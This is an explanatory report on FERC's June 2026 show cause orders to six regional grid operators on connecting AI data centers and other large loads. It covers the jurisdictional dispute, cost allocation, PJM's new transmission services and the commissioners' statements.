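# Reactions to FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting AI data centers to the grid

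## How data centers get grid power, and the dispute before June 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the independent US agency that regulates interstate transmission of electricity and wholesale power sales. On 18 June 2026 it sent an order to each of six regional grid operators, the organizations that run a region's transmission system and power market without owning the lines. Each order told the operator to justify its rules for connecting data centers and other very large power users, or to propose better ones. The press often refers to the six orders as one order. None of them changed a rule by itself.

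The orders followed eight months of argument over who should control data centers' grid connections and who should pay for them. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to take over these connections, which states and their utilities had always handled. Technology companies wanted faster connections but disagreed about whether federal control would bring them. State regulators saw the proposal as an intrusion on their authority. Many on all sides also cautioned that faster connections would not supply the missing power plants and lines, which has since become the main criticism of the June orders.

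### From a request to live power

Engineers call any user of electricity a load, and data centers are large loads. The threshold in the Energy Department's proposal is 20 megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of 16,500 homes according to *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The data centers that worry grid planners today routinely need more than 200 or 300 MW each.

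A developer starts with the local utility. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, covers all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states. It told FERC in late 2025 that local distribution companies and transmission owners in its region handle requests from new users under state retail rules. The utility wants evidence that the project is real, such as control of the site, a deposit, and perhaps a contract for a minimum term. One utility in northern Illinois had a batch of large-load applications totaling nearly 40,000 MW in the autumn of 2025, according to *DOE directs FERC to accelerate interconnection of data centers*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. On the CSIS ratio, that equals the demand of some 33 million homes, several times the number in Illinois, so much of that demand will surely never arise.

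Engineers then model the network with the new load on it. They check for overloaded lines and voltages outside the safe range, then repeat the test with individual pieces of equipment out of service. PJM said stability studies alone take about six months. If the network cannot carry the load, the engineers list the necessary network upgrades, meaning new or stronger lines, transformers and substations. The developer decides whether to go ahead given the cost of the upgrades. The parties then negotiate agreements and, where the law requires it, file them with a regulator. Construction begins only after the agreements are complete, according to PJM.

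The data center also needs a power supplier, normally a load-serving entity, which is a utility or other supplier that buys power and transmission service on behalf of retail customers. The load-serving entity takes service under the grid operator's tariff (the filed document that sets rates, terms and conditions) and bills the data center at retail. Transmission service can be firm, which the operator guarantees except in emergencies, or non-firm, which the operator may cut when lines are full. A curtailment is an instruction to draw less power, or none, for a time.

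Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, built its new process around that difference. Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025) describes the version SPP filed in October 2025, which covers new industrial and commercial loads of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines and 10 MW or more at lower voltages. A data center can start on provisional, non-firm service, accepting possible curtailment until it has a designated power source and firm transmission. SPP advertised 90 days to study and approve a load alone and 150 days for a load together with a power plant. PJM pointed out that these figures in the filing were best-case, and that by some analyses the whole process would take more than a year with delays.

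### Connections, lines and power plants

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a data center outside a mid-sized city. The utility may take a year to study the request because so many others are waiting. Better procedure can fix that delay, with more engineers, standard forms, and deposits that discourage requests that aren't serious. The study may then show that the only line into the area would overload on hot afternoons. In that case, somebody must build another line, or the data center must agree to draw less power on those afternoons. Even with the new line, the region's power plants may not meet total demand in the worst hour of the year, when the data center and the city compete for the same power. The industry calls this a problem of resource adequacy, which means having enough generating capacity to meet peak demand with a safety margin.

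A faster process can make the last of these problems worse because it brings demand forward without adding supply. Speeding up new plants through the same process can prevent this, as can having the data center actually stop drawing power at the peak. Almost every proposal since 2025 includes both remedies, and people mostly disagree about whether they are reliable.

All three shortages were visible by late 2025. CSIS noted that national studies had found the country was building only a fraction of the high-capacity lines it needed each year. PJM wrote of "tightening supply and resource adequacy concerns". State regulators cited a forecast that US winter peak demand would rise 21.5 percent, to 843,000 MW, by 2034. The forecast came from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

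### Who decides what

Section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates transmission in interstate commerce and wholesale sales. The states regulate retail sales, local distribution and power plants. FERC therefore cannot order a company to build a plant, nor can it choose a plant's site or fuel. If FERC finds a rate or rule under its jurisdiction "unjust and unreasonable", it can replace it under section 206. Utilities and grid operators can propose their own changes under section 205.

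New power plants and new data centers have come under different regulators. In 2003 FERC set standard procedures for connecting generators above 20 MW to the transmission system, and a federal appeals court upheld them in 2007. FERC never set standard procedures for connecting large electricity users such as data centers. A data center that connects to a high-voltage interstate line uses equipment that FERC regulates, but it is also a retail customer, and state commissions have supervised how utilities connect retail customers.

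The states have used this power a good deal. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents the state commissions, described several examples in an April letter to FERC (NARUC, 2026). Virginia created a rate class for large loads with contracts of at least 14 years, collateral, and minimum charges based on the capacity the customer reserves. Ohio approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio under which the largest data centers pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand whether they use it or not, and pay an exit fee if they leave early. AEP Ohio's forecast of new load then fell from about 30,000 MW to 5,600 MW. The Ohio commission took the drop as a sign that speculative projects had dropped out, but some projects may instead have moved to states with less strict terms, and the totals alone can't show which happened.

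Under the Louisiana commission's terms for a Meta data center, the customer must provide the capital for transmission in advance and pay a minimum monthly charge that covers the full annual cost of the planned power plants for 15 years, regardless of use, with a guarantee from Meta. In Michigan, a 1,383 MW data center for an Oracle subsidiary must fully fund energy storage equal to its projected load. State commissions can demand contracts that cover supply as well as connection because they regulate the utility that makes the deal. A federal rule on connections could not directly require the same terms.

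### The Energy Department's proposal of October 2025

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose rules to FERC and set a deadline for a decision. Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative, told Utility Dive that such filings are "extremely rare". The law required FERC to consider the proposal and take final action on it, but not to adopt it. Wright wanted a decision by 30 April 2026.

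The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) consists of a letter and a draft "advance notice of proposed rulemaking". FERC calls this type of notice a "pre-proposal", which asks questions before the agency writes a rule. In the letter, Energy Secretary Chris Wright conceded that FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections". Many of the draft's fourteen principles end in a request for comment, but press summaries made some of them sound firmer than they were.

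The Department's main proposal was federal control over new loads above 20 MW that connect directly to transmission facilities. The 20 MW threshold came from FERC's rule for generators, and the Department asked whether any threshold was necessary. Large loads would pay standard study deposits and withdrawal penalties, as generators do. They would also pay the full cost of the network upgrades assigned to them in the studies, although the Department asked whether they should get the money back over time through credits. Users that agreed to curtailment would receive faster studies. The Department asked "whether such studies can be completed in 60 days" but did not make that a requirement.

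Several principles dealt with co-location, in which a large load and a power plant share one connection to the grid. In the Department's example, a 500 MW data center beside a 600 MW plant might request the right to inject 100 MW into the grid but none to withdraw power. Engineers would study the site using those figures, and its utility would pay for transmission based on its withdrawal rights. The site would have to install protective equipment that prevents it from withdrawing more power than its rights allow. An existing plant that wanted to partly leave the grid to serve a new load beside it would first need a reliability study looking at least three years ahead, and would pay for any upgrades its departure required.

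Wright's legal case started with the rule for generators. He argued that if connecting them is a critical part of open access to transmission, so is connecting a large load. The Department added that such connections directly affect wholesale rates, which FERC regulates, and that the proposal left retail sales and the siting of plants to the states. It relied on *New York v. FERC* (2002), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the Act covers interstate transmission whether the power goes to a reseller or directly to a consumer.

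State regulators cited the same case to argue the opposite. In NARUC's *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025), they pointed to the Court's discussion of areas FERC had promised not to enter, including local service and utilities' supply planning. They also cited section 201(a), which limits federal authority to matters the states do not regulate, and section 212(h), which bars FERC from ordering transmission directly to an end user. They argued that FERC's long silence amounted to an admission that the states had authority in this area.

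That last step is the weakest in their argument. In the 2002 case, the Court let FERC leave alone the transmission component of "bundled" retail sales, where customers buy power and delivery together. It treated this as a choice within the agency's discretion, so FERC may still have the power it chose not to use. Kent Chandler, a former chair of Kentucky's utility regulator, took roughly this view in E&E News' *Regulators press FERC on state authority as Trump promotes data centers*, saying that a large-load rule was probably within a jurisdiction FERC had declined to exercise. But the Court did not decide that FERC may regulate how a retail customer connects, and the ban in section 212(h) gives the states an argument based on the statute's text rather than on silence. If a federal rule had been challenged in court, either side would have had a fair chance of winning.

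### Federal or state control

Comments were due on 21 November 2025 and replies on 5 December. The docket eventually held more than 3,500 pages. Wright's proposal was meant to help the technology industry, but only part of the industry wanted it.

OpenAI made the most far-reaching request. According to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet that reviewed the filings, the company asked for a "national interest" designation for loads above 250 MW, with a federal fast track that transmission providers would have to follow. In its reply comments, OpenAI (2025) cited competition with China, calling electricity a "strategic national asset" and writing that China had added 429,000 MW of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of the entire US grid. A faster procedure for connecting data centers would not close that gap in generating capacity.

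The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, complained that differing state rules caused uncertainty and delay, but urged "a measured approach that recognizes the historic balance of federal and state roles". Meta warned against a single national solution and preferred guidance, best practices and perhaps minimum standards. Amazon thanked the Department for opening the discussion in a way that respected jurisdictional boundaries. CSIS grouped technology companies and developers with supporters of a stronger federal role. That is fair as a broad description, but most of the big companies stopped well short of supporting federal preemption in the filings that Latitude Media quotes. They were negotiating contracts with utilities and states, and a long lawsuit over jurisdiction would not have helped them.

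NARUC opposed federal control and offered cooperation instead. It argued that state commissions balance the interests of all customer classes when they set retail rates, and that they can't maintain that balance if a federal agency removes the largest customers from the process. It counted at least 20 states that had approved or were considering tariffs or similar measures for large loads. In its *Initial Comments* (2025), NASUCA, the consumer advocates' association, called the plan an "unprecedented expansion" of FERC's jurisdiction and complained that it lacked key details.

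In a statement quoted in ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*, Mark Christie, a Republican who had chaired FERC until the summer of 2025, called the proposal "one of the biggest federal power grabs at the expense of the states" in his 21 years as a state and federal regulator. He also asked whether mandatory connection of large loads could threaten reliable service if the grid operator didn't have enough generation available, and whether households would bear the cost.

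The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, sided with the states on authority over retail connections. Few parties liked a 20 MW threshold. The institute wanted 100 MW, and Meta suggested 75 MW. PJM feared that a 20 MW threshold would overload the process with projects that were not causing the problem.

PJM said it would run a federal process if told to and saw some benefit in uniform rules, but it doubted nearly every practical detail. It said that sixty days was "not likely to be feasible" in the near term, that a new process would need at least 12 months to start after FERC approved the rules, and that a separate queue for data centers could slow the studies of new power plants. PJM suggested that FERC instead give early guidance on matters clearly within its authority, including transmission services, cost allocation and resource adequacy. FERC's June orders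 were closer to this suggestion than to Wright's plan.

### Who pays, and who goes first

Paying "100 percent of upgrade costs" can mean two very different arrangements. Suppose a data center needs $100 million of new lines. Under direct assignment, it pays the $100 million and gets nothing back. Under a crediting scheme, it pays first and then receives credits over some years. If the credits return the whole sum, other customers end up paying for the lines through general transmission rates, though they still benefit because the data center provided the financing and took the risk that it would never open. Microsoft wanted the crediting scheme, arguing that a new line also benefits the rest of the grid. Google's position was closer to the Department's. It accepted transmission charges based on withdrawal rights and endorsed long contracts with minimum payments.

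Utilities preferred the older practice of rolled-in rates, in which the utility finances the line and recovers the money from all users of the system, because they earn a return on money they invest but not on money a customer contributes. The transmission owners in PJM objected that nobody could force them to build and run "vast portions of the transmission system without compensation". Utilities clearly have a financial interest in sharing the cost, but another argument for sharing is that a line built for one data center can relieve congestion for everyone. Steelmakers said a technology company can absorb the full cost of an upgrade but a new electric arc furnace mill almost certainly cannot, and they asked to stay under state rules.

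The technology companies also disagreed about flexibility. OpenAI argued that loads able and willing to limit their draw from the grid should get priority over those that are not. Meta opposed reserving faster treatment for flexible loads because many data centers can tolerate little downtime in a year, and because strict rules can limit the use of their backup generators outside emergencies. According to White & Case, participants at a FERC conference in October 2025 thought that centers training AI models might be able to scale back their power use, while those answering users' requests or running cloud services might not.

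In 2025, PJM proposed that large loads accept curtailment before other customers in grid emergencies. In return, they would not pay for capacity, the charge that keeps enough plants available for peak demand. Developers objected that this was discriminatory and unworkable, and PJM switched to voluntary measures. Its independent market monitor called voluntary curtailment of data centers "regulatory fiction" and argued that data centers should move ahead in the queue only if they brought their own generation. But research that CSIS reviewed found that cutting demand during a small number of critical hours can reduce both the strain on the grid and the need for new plants. The finding holds only where grid operators can see the reduction, enforce it and plan around it, and the monitor argued that voluntary promises don't let them do any of these.

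Co-location produced a similar dispute about what planners may assume. Google argued that a 500 MW data center next to a 500 MW plant has a net flow of zero and should be studied within 90 days. Utilities answered that the plant will sometimes fail, and that the data center will then immediately draw power from the grid. The protective equipment in the Department's draft was meant to prevent this by disconnecting the data center. But an owner who has spent billions on computers may not accept losing power whenever the plant trips, in which case the grid needs to have the full 500 MW available. The utilities also said that such sites use services like voltage support without paying for them. The Department's draft had already partly addressed this complaint by basing charges for these services on the data center's peak demand, without subtracting the neighboring plant's output.

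Parties that agreed on little else worried about supply. The Edison Electric Institute warned that taking existing plants off the grid to serve new data centers would raise reliability and affordability concerns. NARUC's board cautioned that connecting large loads without enough generation could threaten service to existing customers. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate and its allies wanted households protected in such a shortage. They argued that households had paid for capacity and had not caused the shortage, so grid operators should, in rare circumstances, depart from the practice of cutting everyone's power in proportion. The R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, said that if states did not allow flexible service, or held up new plants, "all of this effort could be for naught".

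### From the PJM order to the April notice

On 18 December 2025, while this debate continued, FERC decided a case on co-location in PJM. It had opened the case that February with a show cause order, the same instrument it would use in June 2026. All five commissioners found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it did not set out clearly how a data center attached to a power plant could obtain service, or at what price. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*, another law firm's summary, lists the remedies. PJM had to offer three new transmission services for such users and explain how new plants could connect faster. It also had to revise its treatment of customers with their own generators, whose demand it did not fully count when planning for resource adequacy.

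PJM had asked FERC to wait until the larger question was settled. The independent power producers welcomed the decision. It was legally cautious because FERC dealt with the plant's connection and transmission service, and left retail sales, where plants are built and the choice of generation to the states, as Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* noted. FERC could therefore change much of how data centers get power without claiming authority over their connection as retail customers.

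PJM filed its new rules in January and February 2026. In April FERC sent parts of them back for revision, and the full set of services would probably not be available until 2027, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*. Developers would then have waited about two years from the first show cause order for rules they could use. By contrast, SPP wrote its own proposal, filed it under section 205, and received FERC's approval within three months, in January 2026.

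In March 2026 several large technology companies signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026) summarized it as a promise by the companies to bring their own energy and pay for the grid upgrades their operations need. The promise to bring energy went further than Wright's proposal, which did not require data centers to add any supply. But the pledge is voluntary, and some industry experts doubted that it would protect household bills. Its terms would bind a company only if they were written into a contract or tariff, and states control most of the contracts and tariffs that govern supply to retail customers. NARUC wrote in its April letter that states could already assign transmission costs to data centers and that "there is no regulatory gap", only a lack of detailed information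 from the grid operators.

Three days later, on 16 April, FERC announced that it would miss Wright's deadline. In the *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), the commissioners agreed that reform was urgent, listed the PJM and SPP decisions as progress, and noted that they had rejected filings that exceeded their jurisdiction. They promised to act by the end of June in a manner "quick, efficient, and legally durable", but did not say whether that meant a national rule.

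## 18 June 2026: what the six orders require

FERC opened six separate cases instead of writing a national rule. There is one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction: PJM, SPP, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), and the operators for California, New York and New England. The companies that own the transmission lines in each region must answer as well. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, FERC Chairman Laura Swett considered this a much quicker way to lasting reform than a single rule. The drawback is that the orders do not cover much of the Southeast and West, where there is no regional grid operator. FERC could only recommend that utilities there consider similar changes.

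The six orders share a common design, adjusted for each region. The stakes are highest in PJM, which expects its peak demand to grow by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030 and attributes 30,000 MW of that growth to data centers.

### What a show cause order can do

FERC can replace a rule under section 206 only after a final finding that the rule is unlawful. It made no such finding in June. In its PJM order, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC took the preliminary view that the tariff seemed unjust and unreasonable without clearer and more consistent rules for serving large loads. PJM and its transmission owners could argue that the tariff is lawful without such rules, or explain which changes would fix the problem if FERC made its preliminary view final.

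FERC "strongly" encouraged a third response, in which the operator files its own new rules under section 205 and FERC reviews them. If the operator offers nothing useful, FERC can finish the section 206 case and impose its own rules. The orders prescribe no rules that an operator must adopt, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out, so this threat gives them their force. FERC also set the earliest refund date the law allows, the day the notice of the case appeared in the Federal Register. If it later finds the rates unlawful, it can order refunds back to that date.

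To avoid disrupting deals already under way, FERC told PJM to propose a reasonable transition period for existing contracts and to allow time to complete agreements that were close to signing.

The states and the Energy Department had disagreed over the extent of FERC's jurisdiction, and FERC claimed less than Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked it to. It asserted exclusive jurisdiction over how grid operators and transmission owners study requests for transmission service. It reasoned that these studies determine which network upgrades are necessary, and that the cost of the upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. It left the states authority over retail sales, which companies may make them, and where data centers may be built. FERC wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" the rest of its jurisdiction at this time.

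To stay within these limits, FERC directed most of the proposed rules at the "eligible customer", the party that takes transmission service. This is usually the data center's load-serving entity. The data center itself qualifies only where state law or the utility allows it to buy transmission separately from power. This approach puts FERC in a much stronger legal position than Wright's plan would have, because FERC has long regulated transmission service to utilities. But most of the obligations then fall on the utility, which has to pass them on to the data center by contract.

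### Five categories, with allowances for PJM and SPP

In a fact sheet issued with the orders, FERC grouped the reforms into five categories:

1. application and study processes, including the use of newer transmission technologies
2. protection against cost shifts, and public information about transmission costs
3. co-location, and generators on the customer's side of the meter
4. new transmission services for flexible large loads
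5. studies of power plants that serve large loads nearby

FERC excused PJM from the co-location category because FERC was already addressing co-location in a case it had opened in February 2025. It issued a further decision in that case on 18 June. PJM still had to explain how it would connect new power plants that serve large co-located loads.

SPP already had three measures that cover much of the first, fourth and fifth categories. In January 2026 FERC approved its study process for large loads and a companion process for connecting power plants near them. On 5 June FERC approved a non-firm service that a large load can use for up to seven years while it arranges a firm supply. FERC singled out the two study processes in the fact sheet but did not list any category from which it excused SPP. None of the three measures is a cost recovery agreement or a public database of upgrade costs, so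 SPP probably had the most left to do on costs.

### Studies

Each transmission owner in PJM has its own procedure for studying new loads. PJM does further studies, but it subjects local upgrades from the owner's planning only to a "do no harm" test, which checks that they don't make the wider system less reliable. FERC found nothing in PJM's tariff that deals specifically with studies for large loads. It was concerned that engineers might miss risks to the grid, that developers and utilities would dispute methods and delays, and that speculative requests would slow down serious ones.

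New rules would have to define a large load, and FERC suggested a new commercial or industrial customer that connects at more than 69 kilovolts and has a load of 50 MW or more at a single site. The 20 MW threshold given in some press reports comes from the Energy Department's proposal. A 30 MW data center would have come under that proposal but would fall outside FERC's definition. PJM can propose a different threshold to suit its own system.

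FERC wanted PJM to accept applications at any time, charge a nonrefundable fee, and demand larger commitments as a project moves through the studies. Applicants would also have to disclose similar requests they had made elsewhere for the same data center. For comparison, SPP charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if the project needs a detailed simulation of very fast electrical disturbances. These amounts are small for a developer planning to spend billions, so discouraging speculation depends mostly on the later commitments.

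The studies should take no more than 60 to 90 calendar days. At the end of that period, the utility receives a report that lists the necessary equipment, with a nonbinding estimate of its cost and construction time. If the equipment includes a new high-voltage line, the data center may still wait years for full service. Press accounts sometimes wrongly present the study period as the time in which a data center will get power.

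A deadline of 60 to 90 days is ambitious even for studies. FERC relied on companies that supported a 60-day limit and on SPP's 90-day process, which it had approved only five months earlier. It also cited PJM's comments among those that noted SPP's timeline or supported 90 days, although PJM had described SPP's figures as best-case and doubted that 60 days was feasible. There is therefore little evidence that a region as large as PJM can meet the deadline. FERC allowed PJM to argue this in its response.

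Engineers would also have to consider alternatives to conventional upgrades in every study, even if the customer doesn't ask. The alternatives include conductors that carry more current, devices that redirect power from crowded lines to emptier ones, and ratings that let a line carry more in cool or windy weather. Trade groups for these technologies told FERC that such alternatives can often add capacity within one to three years. The transmission owner could still choose a conventional upgrade, but the study report would have to show why the alternatives wouldn't work, or wouldn't be cheaper or faster. The choice also affects other customers, who may pay part of the bill.

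The grid operator needs to monitor a data center after it starts up. FERC asked PJM to justify the lack of requirements for hourly demand forecasts, live data and equipment for disconnecting a large load remotely. It also brought up limits on how quickly a site may change its demand, and "ride-through" standards, which require equipment to stay connected during brief disturbances. Grid operators worry that many data centers may switch to backup power at the same moment, because the sudden loss of so much demand can itself destabilize the grid. SPP already limits large loads to changes of 20 MW per minute unless it instructs otherwise. PJM would write such conditions into a standard service agreement so that it could enforce them.

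### Who covers the cost if a data center comes up short

When a transmission owner builds an upgrade, it adds the cost to its revenue requirement, the total it may collect from transmission customers each year. In PJM, the customers in the owner's zone share the cost of local projects, while the cost of regional projects can spread much further. Buckeye Power, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10,000 MW of new load in the Dominion zone, mostly from data centers, had led to around $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

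If the data center uses less power than planned, or never opens, other transmission customers pay more. State tariffs for large loads protect the customers of the utility that serves the data center, but they may do nothing for neighboring utilities that share the same transmission costs. The Kansas commission, which has approved minimum transmission payments for large loads, said those payments could not protect Kansas customers from the cost of regional lines built for data centers that never open.

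FERC's remedy is a cost recovery agreement among the grid operator, the transmission owner and the eligible customer. The eligible customer promises a minimum contribution to the owner's revenue requirement, based on the amount of service it requested, and provides financial security for that promise. If the load is smaller than expected or never arrives, the eligible customer makes up the difference.

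Suppose a transmission owner spends $200 million on upgrades for a data center. The owner needs $24 million a year to cover its return on the investment, depreciation, taxes and upkeep. The data center opens at partial size and pays $15 million a year toward transmission. Without an agreement, the owner's other transmission customers pay the remaining $9 million through their rates, including utilities that had no part in the project. If an agreement instead sets a minimum contribution of $24 million a year, the data center's utility must cover the $9 million. If the data center never opens, the utility owes all $24 million.

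FERC's agreement protects neighboring utilities well, but whether the utility can recover that $9 million from the data center depends on their retail contract, which the state commission regulates. Under strict minimum-payment terms like AEP Ohio's, the utility would probably recover much of the money. Under a weak contract, its households and small businesses could end up paying.

FERC declined to find that agreements made directly with data centers were necessary, though utilities including Commonwealth Edison in Illinois and PECO in Pennsylvania have already filed them voluntarily. It said that companies that sign such agreements should file them with FERC, and it asked whether an agreement with a data center could replace the one with the eligible customer if it gave equal or better protection. It also said that a utility could count security the data center had already posted under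 a retail contract, so that nobody has to guarantee the same debt twice.

This differs from Wright's proposal that large loads pay 100 percent of their assigned upgrade costs. FERC did not change the existing methods of dividing regional transmission costs. A data center that arrives on time and at full size would pay ordinary transmission charges, and the agreement would matter only if those charges fell below the promised minimum. FERC did not set the minimum, and it asked for advice on how to treat data centers that build up their demand over several years.

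The public data requirement responds to a complaint from state regulators, who said at a joint meeting with FERC in February 2026 that they couldn't assign transmission costs to large loads without knowing which costs the loads had caused. PJM publishes a list of projects with their costs and main reasons, but a project listed under "load growth" could be for a data center or new housing. FERC proposed a searchable page on PJM's website showing the large loads planned in each zone, the local upgrades they require, and the estimated costs. The proposal leaves out upgrades from PJM's regional planning process, which has its own disclosure rules, so states would still have to look elsewhere for the full cost of a data center's upgrades.

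### Three services for data centers that can limit their draw

In the separate co-location case, FERC settled many of the terms for three new transmission services in PJM. Ordinary network service is firm, and the operator plans enough lines to supply the customer's whole demand. A data center with its own power plant may need much less than that. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued the same day as the six orders, sets out alternatives for data centers that are willing and able to limit what they take from the grid.

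Interim network service is temporary and non-firm. A data center can use it while the transmission owner builds the upgrades needed for ordinary network service, and it converts to ordinary service automatically when the upgrades are finished. PJM offers only as much as it thinks the grid can reliably provide. The customer pays the normal network transmission rate but no capacity charge. PJM can curtail the service when lines cannot carry enough power, or when the region is short of generating capacity or reserves. It does this before calling on customers who are paid to reduce their demand as an emergency approaches.

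Non-firm contract demand service is permanent, but it provides power only when the grid has room. The customer chooses a maximum in megawatts, which can be zero if its data center is never meant to draw from the grid. PJM can refuse a reservation if the lines are full. It can also curtail the service when lines become constrained, or before it calls on paid demand reductions.

Firm contract demand service is also permanent and guarantees power up to a chosen maximum. PJM gives it the same priority as ordinary network service, so PJM curtails the contracted amount only when it would also curtail other firm customers, as in a grid emergency. The customer pays for transmission and capacity based on the contracted amount, but pays for two smaller services, which keep the grid's frequency stable and restart it after a blackout, based on the data center's full demand. The minimum term is one year,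 and FERC rejected the transmission owners' request for five years.

A customer can combine the contract services. For example, a hypothetical 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW power plant might buy 100 MW of firm service and 400 MW of non-firm service. On a mild day when the plant is out for repairs, the data center can draw the full 500 MW from the grid if PJM has approved the reservation. If the plant fails on a hot afternoon and PJM curtails the non-firm service, the data center must reduce its grid draw to 100 MW, using control equipment that keeps it from drawing more.

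PJM had wanted a much narrower version. Under its plan, the two contract services together would have had to cover the data center's entire demand, and customers could have used non-firm service only while the neighboring plant was out. PJM argued that it does not plan the grid to carry these loads, and that serving them every day would leave less margin for unexpected failures. Its market monitor went further, arguing that data centers would need the service regularly because power plants break down regularly, and that the system would become unmanageable if many data centers relied on it.

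FERC rejected both restrictions. It said that PJM already studies the effect of a co-located load when it studies the plant, and that PJM can refuse non-firm service when the grid has no spare capacity. This is a good answer to the worry about overloaded lines, provided the control equipment works. It does much less to address the data center's risk of losing its own plant and its grid supply at the same time.

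The rules for interim service led to another dispute, over whether a data center could keep using power from the plant next door during a curtailment. PJM wanted to prevent this. Enchanted Rock, a company that supplies on-site generators, objected that a developer might pay for a plant and then see PJM use its power for other customers while the developer's own data center went without. FERC decided that the data center can't count on the plant during a curtailment if the plant has committed its capacity to the region. The plant can keep supplying the data center if it has no grid connection service yet, or only provisional service.

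Customers still can't predict how often PJM will curtail them. Clean energy trade groups asked for exact triggers and estimates of curtailment hours, and warned that data centers would otherwise choose ordinary firm service. FERC required PJM to put the order of curtailment in its tariff, but let it leave the detailed triggers to its manuals and individual service agreements so that operators can respond to conditions as they arise. That flexibility is reasonable for running a grid, but it makes the services hard to finance, because a lender will want to know whether a data center should expect to lose 20 hours a year or 500. FERC also ordered PJM to publish an annual report on the services, which should eventually help, but the earliest customers will have to sign before it comes out.

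The start date was also unsettled. PJM had proposed 1 June 2029, citing in part the schedule of its capacity market, in which it buys commitments from power plants three years ahead. The power company Vistra and the Data Center Coalition objected. FERC gave PJM 60 days to provide more information about the date.

### Flexible loads and nearby power plants

The three services were first meant for data centers attached to power plants. In the fourth category, FERC asked why PJM shouldn't also offer them to large loads that have no plant beside them but can limit how much power they draw. A data center might move some of its computing to another region for a few hours, or run on batteries. If engineers can count on this, they may be able to connect the data center without building a line needed only in the busiest hours of the year. FERC recognized that the services would complicate planning,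 since planners would have to guess years ahead how many data centers will choose non-firm service, and where. It asked PJM how it would handle this.

The last category deals with supply. When a new power plant applies to connect, engineers normally study how its output will affect the wider grid. Eolian, an energy project developer, told FERC that PJM had studied one of its plants without including the new demand reasonably expected nearby. The study called for costly upgrades, and Eolian canceled the plant. FERC wanted a study process that accounts for a plant's commitment to serve a large load close by, for example no more than two substations away. If the plant always matches its output to the data center's demand, engineers need to study only the local effects.

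PJM could do this in several ways. The plant could temporarily agree to follow the hourly forecast of the data center's demand until it gets regular connection service. A new plant and a new data center could share an existing plant's grid connection, with equipment that keeps their combined output within the limit already approved. Or they could build a new connection together and send no power to the grid. Each option could bring a plant into service sooner, but only if a developer has decided to build it and can get the equipment.

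FERC treated the wider shortage of generation separately. It ordered each operator to report within 30 days on how it intends to ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads. The report had to cover the proposals under discussion, upcoming votes, and the expected dates of any filings. FERC welcomed PJM's efforts, including an emergency purchase of new capacity, but feared they "may fall short" as old plants retire and supplies tighten. It still required only a report, and the June order does not require PJM to show that it has enough generation before a new data center connects.

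### The timetable

FERC set these deadlines for the PJM case, and the main ones are the same for all six operators.

| Time limit | Approximate date in 2026 | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the order | Mid-July | Report on generation for large loads |
| 45 days after the order | Early August | Any request for abeyance, a pause in the case |
| 60 days after the order | 17 August | Defense of the tariff, or an explanation of changes that would fix it |
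| Up to 90 days more | Mid-November | The same response, if FERC granted the longest pause |
| 30 days after each response | Mid-September to mid-December | Comments from other interested parties |

An operator could ask to pause all or part of the case to work out its own section 205 proposal with the companies and states in its region. FERC said it would not grant these requests "reflexively". It expected a thorough description of the planned proposal and a specific filing date, and warned that it would look "with great disfavor" on anyone who asked for more than 90 days. FERC set no deadline for its own final decision.

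## How the five commissioners explained their votes

All five FERC commissioners voted for the orders, and each wrote a separate statement, called a concurrence, to explain why. Concurrences have no legal force, but they are the best early evidence of what each commissioner will look for in grid operators' filings, which any three commissioners can vote to accept or reject. "We are unified in protecting the American ratepayer," Chairman Laura Swett told POLITICO after the vote (Tamborrino and Kirkland, *Energy regulator dives into fight over data center connections*, 2026). The commissioners shared that aim but were less united on whether the proposed rules would achieve it.

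### Speed, and why there was no national rule

Swett (2026) mostly explained why FERC had not written a single national rule. She argued that the regions had moved in different directions since October 2025 and that a national rule would take too long. FERC has to propose such a rule, issue a final version, answer requests for rehearing, and then review filings from every company that must comply. As one example, Swett cited FERC's latest reform of power plant connections, which began in July 2021 and was still in the compliance stage in June 2026. She also cited the rule that opened wholesale markets to groups of small resources such as home batteries. FERC proposed it in November 2016, and some operators had still not put it fully into effect.

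Those are slow cases, and the earlier show cause order to PJM is a fairer comparison. That order will have taken about two years to produce a full set of usable services, while FERC approved SPP's voluntary proposal in three months. So Swett's approach will save a lot of time only if most operators file good proposals of their own.

Commissioner Judy Chang pointed out a drawback of this approach in her statement in FERC's *Docket No. EL26-71-000*, one of the six cases. Each order opens a contested case, so rules against private ("ex parte") discussions now bar commissioners from talking informally about the issues with the parties, or even with state regulators. Commissioners therefore depend more on written comments, and the timetable leaves little time to write good ones. Construction Dive quoted Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute as expecting "relatively cursory reports, not detailed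 reform proposals".

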